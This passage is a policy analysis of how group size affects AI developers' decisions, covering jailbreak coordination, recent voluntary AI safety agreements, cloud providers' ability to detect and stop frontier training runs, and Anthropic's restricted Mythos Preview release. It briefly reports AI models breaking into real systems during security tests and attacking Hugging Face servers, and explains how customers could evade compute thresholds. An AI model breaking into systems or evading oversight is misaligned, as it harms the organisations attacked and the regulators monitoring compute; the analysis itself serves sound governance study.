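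The Parliament's role may help explain why more countries slow trade agreements but not necessarily EU laws. A country can refuse to sign a trade agreement, so each additional country adds a veto. In the Council, many decisions need only a qualified majority, and Toshkov finds that the new members were rarely able to block or seriously delay a law even when they voted together. The Parliament can block a law if it has equal powers with the Council. Häge (2012) found that the Council took more than twice as long to decide in policy areas where a treaty change had given the Parliament equal powers. Some of that time may have been spent on extra procedural steps rather than disagreement. Even so, giving the Parliament a veto seems to have delayed decisions more than adding ten countries that could not block a law individually.

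This suggests that an AI coalition's speed may depend more on how many members have a veto than on how many members it has. If each of the Frontier Model Forum's six present members has a veto, a 20-member Forum that decides by majority might be faster. None of these studies measured AI coalitions, though. Testing the idea would require records of when each group received a proposal, when each member answered and whose agreement the group needed. The Forum could keep such records without revealing the flaws its members discuss.

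### How to shorten the wait

Delegating authority can save more time than shrinking the group. In the earlier example, reducing the group from eight parties to four shortens the expected wait for clearance from 14 days to 10. If all eight stay but each gives a representative enough authority to answer in one day on average instead of five, the wait falls to less than three days. The representatives need this authority before the question arises, and they need to know its limits. A company might let its head of security approve a warning about a jailbreak but is unlikely to let them agree to withdraw its main product.

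A deadlocked group can also delegate the final decision. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) study disputes in which each side knows the quality of only its own proposal. Waiting has some value in these disputes because a side with a better proposal may hold out longer. Choosing at random on the first day saves time but may select a worse proposal. Farrell and Simcoe find that a neutral party with the power to break deadlocks can improve on both methods, even if it doesn't know which proposal is better.

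The IETF gives its chairs a weaker form of this power. A working group needs only "rough consensus", which means support from well over 51% of active participants, and its chair decides when the group has reached it. Participants can appeal, and a steering group reviews the result. Standards still slowed as commercial conflict grew, so letting a chair overrule minor objections is not enough. Someone may also need the authority to choose between two well-supported proposals.

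Deadlines work best with a default outcome. Suppose the eight parties have ten days to answer, and each still needs five days on average. The chance that all eight answer in time is about 31%. If silence counts as consent, the group has a decision by the tenth day. If silence counts as refusal, the proposal fails more than two-thirds of the time because at least one party is late.

The choice of default can also favour one side. If the group will automatically adopt OpenAI's test after a week, Google has little reason to hold out, but strong reason to object to that default when the group sets its rules. At the IETF, a draft expires after six months if its authors do not revise it. This removes abandoned proposals, but it pressures the authors rather than their opponents, who may be happy to have no standard. For a warning about a jailbreak, silence could reasonably count as consent, since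 publishing a slightly imperfect warning usually does less harm than publishing none. A default that withdrew a company's model because its lawyers missed a deadline would be much harder to justify, and few companies would join a group that had one.

Small drafting groups reduce the number of conversations without reducing the number of parties that approve the result. Five drafters have only 10 links between them. The IETF already works this way. Drafts in Simcoe's sample had authors from about two organisations on average, while everyone in the working group could comment. A drafting group saves little time if its members all want the same thing and the other parties want something else. The drafting group should include someone from each main camp, even if this leaves out some of the largest companies.

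Parallel clearance means sending the text to every office at once. For eight parties, this cuts the average wait from 40 days to 14. The text must stay fixed during that time, because if one company negotiates a change while the others are still reading, they will be approving different documents. The secretariat can collect all the comments and make the changes together. Two rounds of parallel clearance take about 27 days on average, still less than passing the text from office to office once.

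None of these methods removes the reason to hold out, but negotiating earlier can weaken it. Simcoe finds that standards bodies agree faster when products are not about to reach the market. Farrell and Simcoe add that reducing each side's stake in its own proposal shortens delays and can give everyone more reason to improve the proposals. Developers could therefore agree on a severity scale for jailbreaks before the next serious one appears, while none of them knows whose model it will affect.

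## How the number of parties affects the quality of decisions

A quick decision can still be bad in two ways. The group may judge wrongly, as when developers conclude that a dangerous jailbreak is harmless. Or it may judge correctly but agree on an action too weak to matter, as when developers recognise the danger but promise only to stay alert. Adding parties has different effects on how correct the judgement is and how demanding the action is.

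### Why more judges can be better

The classic argument for large groups is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose several judges vote on a question with two possible answers, such as whether a jailbreak gives attackers a dangerous new ability. If each judge is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100%.

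Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time. With three judges, there is a 21.6% chance that all are right and a 43.2% chance that exactly two are, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With nine judges, the majority is right 73% of the time, and with 101 it is right 98% of the time. The theorem also implies that adding judges makes the majority less accurate if each judge is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a group of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

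The theorem assumes a majority vote, and under other rules a larger group can make worse decisions. Suppose each developer correctly identifies 80% of dangerous models but mistakes 20% of safe models for dangerous ones. If five of eight developers must agree to withhold a model, the group withholds 94% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones. If all eight must agree, it withholds only 17% of dangerous models. Three developers under the same unanimity rule would withhold 51%, so adding five equally accurate developers makes the group much worse at stopping dangerous models, though less likely to withhold safe ones.

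The jury theorem also requires a question with a correct answer, such as whether a prompt produces working attack code. It doesn't apply to deciding how much risk the public should bear in exchange for a useful product, where a larger vote measures opinion rather than accuracy.

### Judges who share their evidence

Developers are unlikely to make independent errors, because they read the same research, use similar tests and sometimes buy those tests from the same supplier. Suppose *n* parties each estimate what share of attacks a safeguard stops, and the group averages the estimates. If the parties' errors are equally large on average and any two parties' errors have correlation *r*, the effective number of independent estimates is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

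The formula gives the number of independent parties whose average estimate would be as accurate as the group's. It comes from the variance of the average, which measures how far the average tends to fall from the truth. Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance by *n*. Averaging reduces the variance less when errors are correlated, because estimates that are all too optimistic do not cancel one another out.

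| Parties | Effective number, *r* = 0 | Effective number, *r* = 0.1 | Effective number, *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between parties' errors is 0.3, going from eight parties to 100 adds the equivalent of less than one independent judge. The effective number of independent judges can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so the limit here is about 3.3 however many parties join. Reducing the correlation among the original eight from 0.3 to 0.1 adds the equivalent of about two judges. These correlations are invented, and the formula applies exactly only to averages, but majority votes also gain less from each new member when errors are correlated.

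Shared evidence can make a large group less accurate than a small one. In *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, Kao and Couzin (2014) modelled animals choosing between two options by majority vote. Some cues look the same to every animal, while each animal perceives other cues independently. In many of the environments they studied, small groups were the most accurate because the shared cues dominated the vote in large groups.

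The same thing could happen to developers that rely on one contractor. Suppose the contractor's report on a model is right 70% of the time, each developer's own tests are right 80% of the time, and each developer is equally likely to vote by the report or by its own tests. A developer then votes correctly 90% of the time when the report is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Overall, one developer is right 75% of the time, a majority of five is right 79% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right only 71% of the time.

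With 101 developers, a wrong report from the contractor almost always produces a wrong majority, so the group is hardly more accurate than the report. With five, sometimes only one or two happen to follow the report, and the others' tests can correct the error. If fewer than three in eight developers relied on the report, most would vote correctly even when it was wrong, and larger groups would again be more accurate than smaller ones.

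Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shared a supplier, Irregular, the contractor for the 2026 security tests in which their models broke into real computer systems. Suppose a committee of the four companies had asked beforehand whether the tests were safely cut off from the internet. If every member had relied on Irregular for its answer, the correlation between their answers would have been 1, and the committee would have had the equivalent of one independent judge.

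Members of a group can keep their judgments partly independent by writing down their conclusions, and the source of their evidence, before any discussion. If eight members all cite the same test, the group at least knows that it has one result rather than eight.

### What committee experiments found

There is modest evidence that groups make better decisions than individuals. *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005), by the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan, compared decisions that Princeton students made alone with decisions they made in groups of five. Because the participants were students, the study is only an analogy for companies.

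In one task, the students drew balls from an electronic urn that began half red and half blue. At an unknown moment, the mix changed to 70% one colour. Students had to say which colour had become more common, and lost points for waiting too long after the change. In the other task, they set interest rates for a simulated economy, trying to keep inflation and unemployment close to their targets. Demand shifted at a random time, unannounced.

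In Blinder and Morgan's experiments, groups scored roughly 3.5% higher than individuals in both tasks. Groups did not wait for significantly more evidence before acting, and requiring unanimity rather than a majority made no significant difference. These results are compatible with the finding that vetoes slow negotiations, because the experiments measured delay in balls drawn or periods of the simulated economy, not in minutes of discussion, and every member of a group wanted the same result.

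In a second experiment, *Leadership in Groups* (2008), Blinder and Morgan compared committees of four and eight. The larger committees did only very slightly better, and appointing a leader brought no improvement. The correlation formula would predict such a small gain, since committee members saw the same economic data. At a correlation of 0.3, going from four members to eight raises the effective number of judges only from 2.1 to 2.6.

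The main weakness of these experiments as a guide to AI developers is that the students had no product to protect. A company may know that its model is dangerous and still vote to release it. The experiments therefore suggest that a small committee is enough to interpret a test result if its members want the right answer.

### The party that does least

In some joint efforts, everyone's result depends on whoever does least. If eight companies know about an unpatched jailbreak and one of them leaks it, the precautions of the other seven are wasted. Economists study this problem with the minimum-effort game.

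Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had students choose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

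When every student chose an effort of 7, none could gain by cutting their own effort, because that would lower the group's minimum and reduce their earnings. But in groups of 14 to 16, the lowest effort soon fell to 1 and stayed there, and by the tenth round about seven in ten students were choosing 1. Of the 14 pairs who kept the same partner, 12 reached 7. Pairs whose members changed partners every round did less well, so small groups helped most when their members could build trust.

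Large groups have this difficulty for the same reason as the five developers in the earlier example of a joint delay. Suppose a student expects every other player to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is worth the risk only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will choose it too. If players choose independently, each of the other two players in a group of three must be at least 71% likely to choose 7. This rises to 91% in a group of eight and 99.3% in a group of 100. Students in large groups may well have wanted to cooperate but had good reason not to try.

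When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, most students in the large groups raised their effort to 7, but the groups fell back to the lowest effort when the cost returned. This suggests, by analogy, that a one-off grant for security work might not create a lasting habit of doing it.

Large groups can coordinate better if they start small. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) had pairs play a minimum-effort game and slowly added players until each group had 12. Groups that began with 12 fell to the lowest effort. Some of the groups that grew gradually still maintained high effort at 12, but only if newcomers had seen how the earlier members played.

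Two or three developers could start by promising to warn one another of serious jailbreaks within 48 hours, then admit others after keeping that promise for a year. New members would need to see a record of how well the founders had kept it. The Frontier Model Forum has also grown gradually, but it publishes no such record for companies considering joining.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

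Unlike the students in these games, who knew exactly what each effort would bring, AI developers do not know how capable a model must be before its release becomes catastrophic. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports experiments on this kind of uncertainty, and Mengesha's argument about collapsing cooperation is based on games of the same type.

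After a chance to make proposals and pledges, groups of ten players decided how many chips to contribute to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When they knew that 150 chips were enough, most groups avoided it. When they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, contributions collapsed and catastrophe became almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss was much less harmful to cooperation than uncertainty about the threshold.

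An example with invented payoffs shows the difference between a known threshold and an uncertain one. Suppose each of ten players loses 1 point for every chip they contribute and 15 points if there is a catastrophe. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has 149 chips, the player who adds the last one gives up 1 point to avoid losing 15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip in that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 1.5 points to the group but only 0.15 to the player who gives up the chip, so each player is better off leaving the contribution to somebody else.

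In a later experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Cooperation stayed poor while the range was wide and improved markedly only when it became narrow. If the same holds for AI, slightly better evaluations will do little to improve cooperation between developers. With an agreed trigger for action, such as a particular score on a biological weapons test, the parties would know exactly what they had promised. They still would not know where the real danger begins, so the agreement would need some penalty or reward to encourage compliance.

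### Three agreements among broad groups

Three broad groups issued texts on AI safety or security in the second half of 2026. On 27 August, OpenAI published an open letter on cyber defence. The signatories included Google, security companies such as CrowdStrike, and banks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) counted more than 100 companies besides OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* counted nearly 130 organisations, and TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* counted more than 150. The counts probably differ because the organisers kept adding names.

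OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, and security companies to make AI defences usable by hospitals and water utilities. It asks governments to pay for the defence of essential services that lack money or staff, and frontier developers to provide "significant funding", training and access to their models. The letter suggests measuring progress by how many organisations have protection, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work, but sets no targets.

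Riley (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale*, repeats Axios' observation that the letter contains no deadlines or spending pledges. A company could therefore sign it without changing anything. Riley also cites a CrowdStrike finding that attackers picked up 88% of newly public demonstration exploits within 48 hours in the first half of the year. A more demanding letter might have committed its signatories to contain a serious flaw in their own products within two days of somebody publishing an exploit.

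The Open Secure AI Alliance began on 27 July with about two dozen technology companies and other organisations. It had more than 120 members by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). That day it proposed guidelines called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Organisations would confidentially report security incidents, misbehaviour by AI agents and near misses. The alliance would analyse the reports, notify the parties affected and identify safeguards that kept failing across its membership.

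SAFE describes a procedure that members could follow, which makes it more practical than the August letter. But it was only a request for comments, and SiliconANGLE mentions no reporting deadline, fee or penalty. Five companies, Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat, led the drafting for a group of more than 120. Microsoft had also given the alliance a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, and Amazon had given it software for controlling what programs may do.

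The third text came out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September. *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that he was inviting about 30 AI leaders. The group was small but varied. *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, the British AI minister and a Vatican adviser among the guests. Buckingham Palace confirmed that China also had a representative there.

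The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks and published ten principles on 4 December. They include that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" and that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". One sentence, quoted in The National, is more specific: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." If a bank's AI agent, running on an OpenAI model, damaged another company's systems, the bank and OpenAI would both be partly responsible under this principle. It leaves open how to divide the cost and what each should have foreseen.

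The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says that the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), an unsigned explainer, says that they carry no penalties and that nobody checks whether companies follow them. It also reports that each principle has practical implications, including that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security.

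Even the list of companies that accepted the principles is uncertain. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia signed on. The foundation's announcement quotes an OpenAI executive who "welcomes" the principles, but it names OpenAI, Anthropic and others only as participants who helped develop the text, which does not necessarily mean they promised to follow it.

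| | August cyber letter | SAFE proposal | Dumfries House principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | More than 100 companies at publication | More than 120 alliance members, with five leading the drafting | About 30 leaders invited to the first meeting |
| Deadlines | None | None reported | None in the ten principles |
| Money | Asks for "significant funding" but gives no sums | None reported, though members gave the alliance software | None in the ten principles |
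| Duties | Recommendations to four groups | A proposed way to report incidents | Voluntary principles |

All three texts require little of the companies behind them, but they are weak evidence that large groups cause weak agreements, because the smallest group produced the vaguest text and one of the largest produced the most practical. Nearly 1,000 people could comment on the EU's code of practice, yet it is stricter than any of the three, probably because independent chairs wrote it to explain existing legal duties.

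The three texts also differed in subject and purpose. OpenAI's letter tried to persuade governments and other organisations to act, SAFE proposed a service, and the Dumfries House principles set out values. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Hassabis praising the royal initiative because it "looks beyond regulation". Judging the principles by their lack of deadlines is therefore a little unfair to their drafters, but it is fair when someone presents them as a safety commitment.

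Weak wording may also be a cause of having many signatories rather than a result, since a text that demands little will attract more of them. Companies that signed the August letter after its publication can't have weakened it by bargaining over the wording, although OpenAI may have kept it mild to attract them. A better test would be to give groups of different sizes the same question, such as how quickly to repair a serious jailbreak, have them all use the same decision rule, and compare the deadlines they agree on.

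### What breadth adds

By the correlation formula, adding outsiders can improve a group's judgment more than adding similar members. Three developers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. Adding five more developers of the same kind raises this to 2.6, while adding one equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it to 2.8. Adding two such outsiders raises it to 3.7, compared with 3.3 for a group of 100 similar developers. An outsider who knows much less about the question would add less, so a group should choose outsiders with relevant knowledge.

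A decision about cyber defence could include an engineer from a water utility or a hospital. Developers may know how quickly a model can find a flaw, but the engineer knows which machines cannot be switched off to install the repair. The August letter suggests other protections where repairs would interrupt an essential service. Developers working alone could easily agree on a two-day repair deadline that hospitals were unable to meet.

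People who might suffer from a decision can also change which question is being decided. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that seemingly objective lists of AI risks result from people's choices about what to name, measure and address. Treating risk as a technical problem favours technical repairs over questions of rights, accountability and compensation. This criticism applies fairly well to the Frontier Model Forum's draft severity scale for jailbreaks. Its four criteria cover what an attacker gains and how easily, but not who would be hurt or whether they could recover. A jailbreak that helped people harass a minority might score low because it added little to existing tools.

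The case for giving affected groups a vote is much stronger for the scale, because it will shape many later decisions and the drafters have time to discuss it. The argument does not show that every group needs a vote on every flaw. Most jailbreaks need fixing within days, and a campaigner for children's safety may have nothing to add to the choice of filter.

Involving more parties can also make a decision more legitimate, meaning that people who had no say in its details still have reason to accept it. According to Thesis9, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the Dumfries House principles but told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. Mengesha argues that companies, for their part, will resist measures that really constrain them unless the rules seem fair, technically justified and consistent across competitors. A company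 that took no part in writing a rule can more easily claim that its rivals designed the rule to hurt it.

Governments may give a broad agreement more weight than companies can. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in January 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group's leaders to ratify an agreement on AI at their Manchester summit that November, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. Such an agreement would reach companies in many more countries than the Forum does, but G20 governments disagree on many more issues than six American developers do, and any of them could refuse to ratify it.

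Adding members matters most when a party's absence would leave a gap in the group's information. As of 4 August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, so its proposed reporting system lacked three of the developers most likely to have serious incidents. The alliance could still have learned of some incidents from victims such as Hugging Face, which helped draft the proposal and whose servers OpenAI's models had attacked in July.

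Whether adding a party helps depends on the task. Extra parties improve the odds when only one has to succeed, as in finding a flaw. If each has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw in a given month, the chance that somebody finds it is 27% with three parties, 57% with eight and almost 100% with 100. But extra parties add risk when a single failure does the harm, as in keeping the flaw secret until a repair is ready. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 3% with three parties, 8% with eight and 63% with 100. A group of 100 could therefore look for flaws together but share the details of each one with only a few members until a repair is ready.

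## What cloud providers can see and stop

A few large cloud providers supply much of the computing power for training AI models, and each usually serves several developers. A regulator with a question about four developers might need to ask only one or two companies. How useful this is depends on what a provider can learn about its customers' work and whether it would act against a customer that pays it a lot.

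### What a provider can observe

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what providers already know, based on privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers. A provider has the customer's name, billing address, payment details and the internet addresses people log in from. For billing, it records how many chips the customer rents, of what type and for how long. To maintain its machines, it also measures their power consumption and the traffic between them, and some providers record how busy each chip is.

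Customers can fake some of this information more easily than the rest. A customer can use a shell company to hide who is paying, but it can hardly hide the number of chips from the company that supplies them. It can also disguise the pattern of its computing, though this would probably slow the work down.

Training a frontier model has a recognisable pattern. In 2024 it typically used tens of thousands of chips, which ran at a fairly steady rate, exchanged data with one another in regular ways and had little contact with the internet. A model that answers the public's questions exchanges data with the internet all the time.

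The provider can't tell from these patterns what the training data contains, how the model works or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. It would have to read the customer's code or data to find out. None of these patterns would have revealed a jailbreak such as the one in Fable 5. "Confidential computing" may eventually help. It uses special hardware in many recent chips, which could let a customer prove one fact, such as that it ran a certain test, while keeping everything else secret. In 2024 nobody had fully validated this for everyday use.

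Even recognising a training run is hard. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but researchers had mostly produced the examples themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. A 5% error rate could also produce many false reports. If a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, 10 of them frontier training runs, and its software is right 95% of the time about both training runs and other jobs, it will flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs. Roughly five in six of its reports to a regulator would then be false. The provider could avoid most of these mistakes by ignoring customers with too few chips for a frontier run, asking the others what they are doing, and investigating when their answers do not match what it observes.

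### From chips and hours to a legal threshold

A provider can work out how much computation a customer used more easily than what it was used for. To calculate the amount, it multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, each chip's maximum operations per second, and the utilisation, which is the share of that maximum the chips achieved.

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can perform up to 10^15 operations per second, which is close to the top speed of Nvidia's H100 in a common number format, and the customer achieves 40% of this:

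20,000 × 8,640,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.9 × 10^25 operations

On the fifteenth day this customer passes 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. It stays below 10^26, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a training run.

However, the result depends heavily on utilisation, which billing records do not show. The same rental would pass 10^26 at any utilisation above 58%. A provider with only the bill can tell that the customer could have crossed the US threshold, but it would need to measure how busy the chips were to tell that the customer probably didn't. The result also depends on the assumed chip speed. Heim and colleagues calculate that about 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation need 90 days to reach 10^26, which implies a top speed of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. At a top speed of 10^15, the same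 chips would take 57 days.

A customer's total also doesn't show how much computing any one model received. The customer could have trained ten smaller models with 6.9 × 10^24 operations each, all below both thresholds. It could also have moved a half-trained model to another provider. If the run in the example lasted 200 days and changed provider halfway, each provider would count 6.9 × 10^25 operations, although the model had received 1.4 × 10^26. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to watch the rate of computing as well as the total, since both providers would notice a customer using 20,000 chips at once. Criminals similarly split large payments into several small ones to avoid automatic bank reports.

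Belfield writes that governments would rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but use computation thresholds because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts and often learns what the model can do only afterwards. He also describes a check that would reveal very little about customers, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run.

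### Four proposed roles

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for providers, and assess whether the technology of 2024 was good enough for each.

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing systems | Protect models and data from theft | Adequate against opportunists, but not against expert attackers with ample resources |
| Keeping records | Store data on who used how much computing power | Highly feasible, since providers already do much of this |
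| Verifying customers and activity | Check identities, the kind of work and the amount of computation | Probably feasible for large customers, but not for details of code or data |
| Helping enforce rules | Limit or end a customer's access | Highly feasible for a whole account, but not for one model among several |

If a law required developers to notify the government before any training run above 10^26 operations, Microsoft would, under the proposal, ask a developer for proof of notification before giving it enough chips for such a run. Microsoft would compare the developer's usage with what the developer declared and report any mismatch to the regulator. It would not share other records unless the law required it to. Airlines similarly check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, but a cloud provider cannot read a customer's code the way an airline reads a passport.

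The proposal also requires somebody to check the providers. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks and perhaps licences, because a provider that screens developers for the government has more opportunity to mislead it. They present the proposal as a conceptual model that needs more legal and technical work, and no government has adopted all of it.

### The law at the end of 2026

The US government had already begun to use providers for some of these tasks. Biden's order called for them to report foreign customers that trained very large models. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). The rule would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to identify their foreign customers. It would also have let the department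 restrict access to US cloud services, according to The National Law Review.

The rule seems never to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but this removed only part of the rule's legal basis. The rule also rested on an order about malicious cyber activity that Trump had issued in 2021.

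Business groups had opposed the rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told the department that customer checks are costly, especially for small businesses, and do little to reduce abuse. This objection is fairly strong against a rule that covered every foreign customer, but weaker against the plan by Heim and colleagues, which covers only the few customers with enough chips to train a frontier model.

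The US government has since treated cloud access mainly as a way for Chinese companies to get round limits on buying advanced chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the worldwide licence requirement for such chips that the outgoing Biden administration announced in January 2025. The Trump administration does not enforce it, but Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says officials still impose many of the framework's customer checks case by case. A rule in the Federal Register also allows some chip exports to China if the buyer screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

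The main gap in export controls was that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them, did not count renting out computing power as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau license remote access and penalise violations (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but did not pass the Senate (Caixin Global, *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026), and the new one had not passed the Senate by mid-November. The Cloud Security Act, a separate bill introduced in June, would allow but not require providers to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

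Without waiting for the Senate, the bureau issued an interim final rule on 16 November that tightens controls on remote access to advanced chips, including through data centres in third countries, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) connects the rule with Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips.

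These measures concern foreign customers. They do not require Google to report an American developer that trains a dangerous model on its computers, and Biden's order gave the government no power to make a provider stop such a customer. Heim and colleagues wanted to include domestic developers because their models could also pose serious risks.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to a cloud provider only if it supplies such models itself. But EU law requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use, data traffic and other figures. These reports can help a regulator find large sites, but not determine which customer used the power or why.

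Cloud providers' own policies leave similar gaps. Providers keep usage records for billing and fraud detection, and they hand over information when the law compels them. But they generally promise not to look at a customer's data without permission, except to keep their systems running or to obey the law. Heim and colleagues suggest adding safety conditions to the terms of service, which a provider could do without waiting for legislation.

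### A provider's levers over a developer

A cloud provider can turn down a new customer, limit how many chips a customer can use, stop a suspicious job or close an account. These measures are most powerful in the middle of a training run, because training a frontier model has required tens of thousands of chips in one place and another provider is unlikely to have that many idle.

A provider has several reasons not to use this power. If the contract does not allow it to end service on safety grounds, it may have to pay damages. It would also lose revenue, since a large training job can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. And if it has invested in the developer, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic, ending service would lower the value of its stake. Heim and colleagues warn that companies with such close ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They recommend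 extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and rules that keep providers independent enough of their customers.

Privacy is a commercial concern as well as a legal one. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to make Microsoft give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. Foreign developers may therefore prefer a local provider, particularly if American ones begin monitoring their training runs for the government.

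Over a longer period, a developer can also move to another provider. Anthropic has agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom, so none of them is its only source of computing power. Developers are also becoming less dependent on Nvidia. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports JPMorgan's estimate that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading developers has fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025. Google and Meta have their own data centres, which no outside provider can switch off.

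Suppliers can put similar pressure on the providers themselves. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, Nvidia told buyers in November that it would not sell chips to companies that rent out more than half of them to Chinese firms, and that certain cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its chip-location tracking technology. Nvidia was under heavy pressure from Congress at the time, so this is poor evidence that a supplier would give up sales without such pressure.

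### Releasing Mythos Preview to selected organisations

Hosted computing also allows a milder form of control than refusing service. A developer that runs its model on computers it owns or rents can choose who may send the model requests, record those requests and end users' access. It can't control use in these ways once people have their own copies of the model.

Anthropic used this method for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April 2026 it gave the model to a group of organisations under the name Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic chose about 50 partners in all. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the three large cloud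 providers, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, among the first partners.

Including the cloud providers in Project Glasswing made sense because many other companies rent their systems and benefit from each repair to them. It also gave three companies that develop competing models early access to Anthropic's most capable model. The software developer Simon Willison thought Anthropic was justified in restricting the model to security researchers (Willison 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

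Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first results on 22 May. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of them, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws had been fixed.

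Its figures are more complete for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
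| Real and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked ones | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

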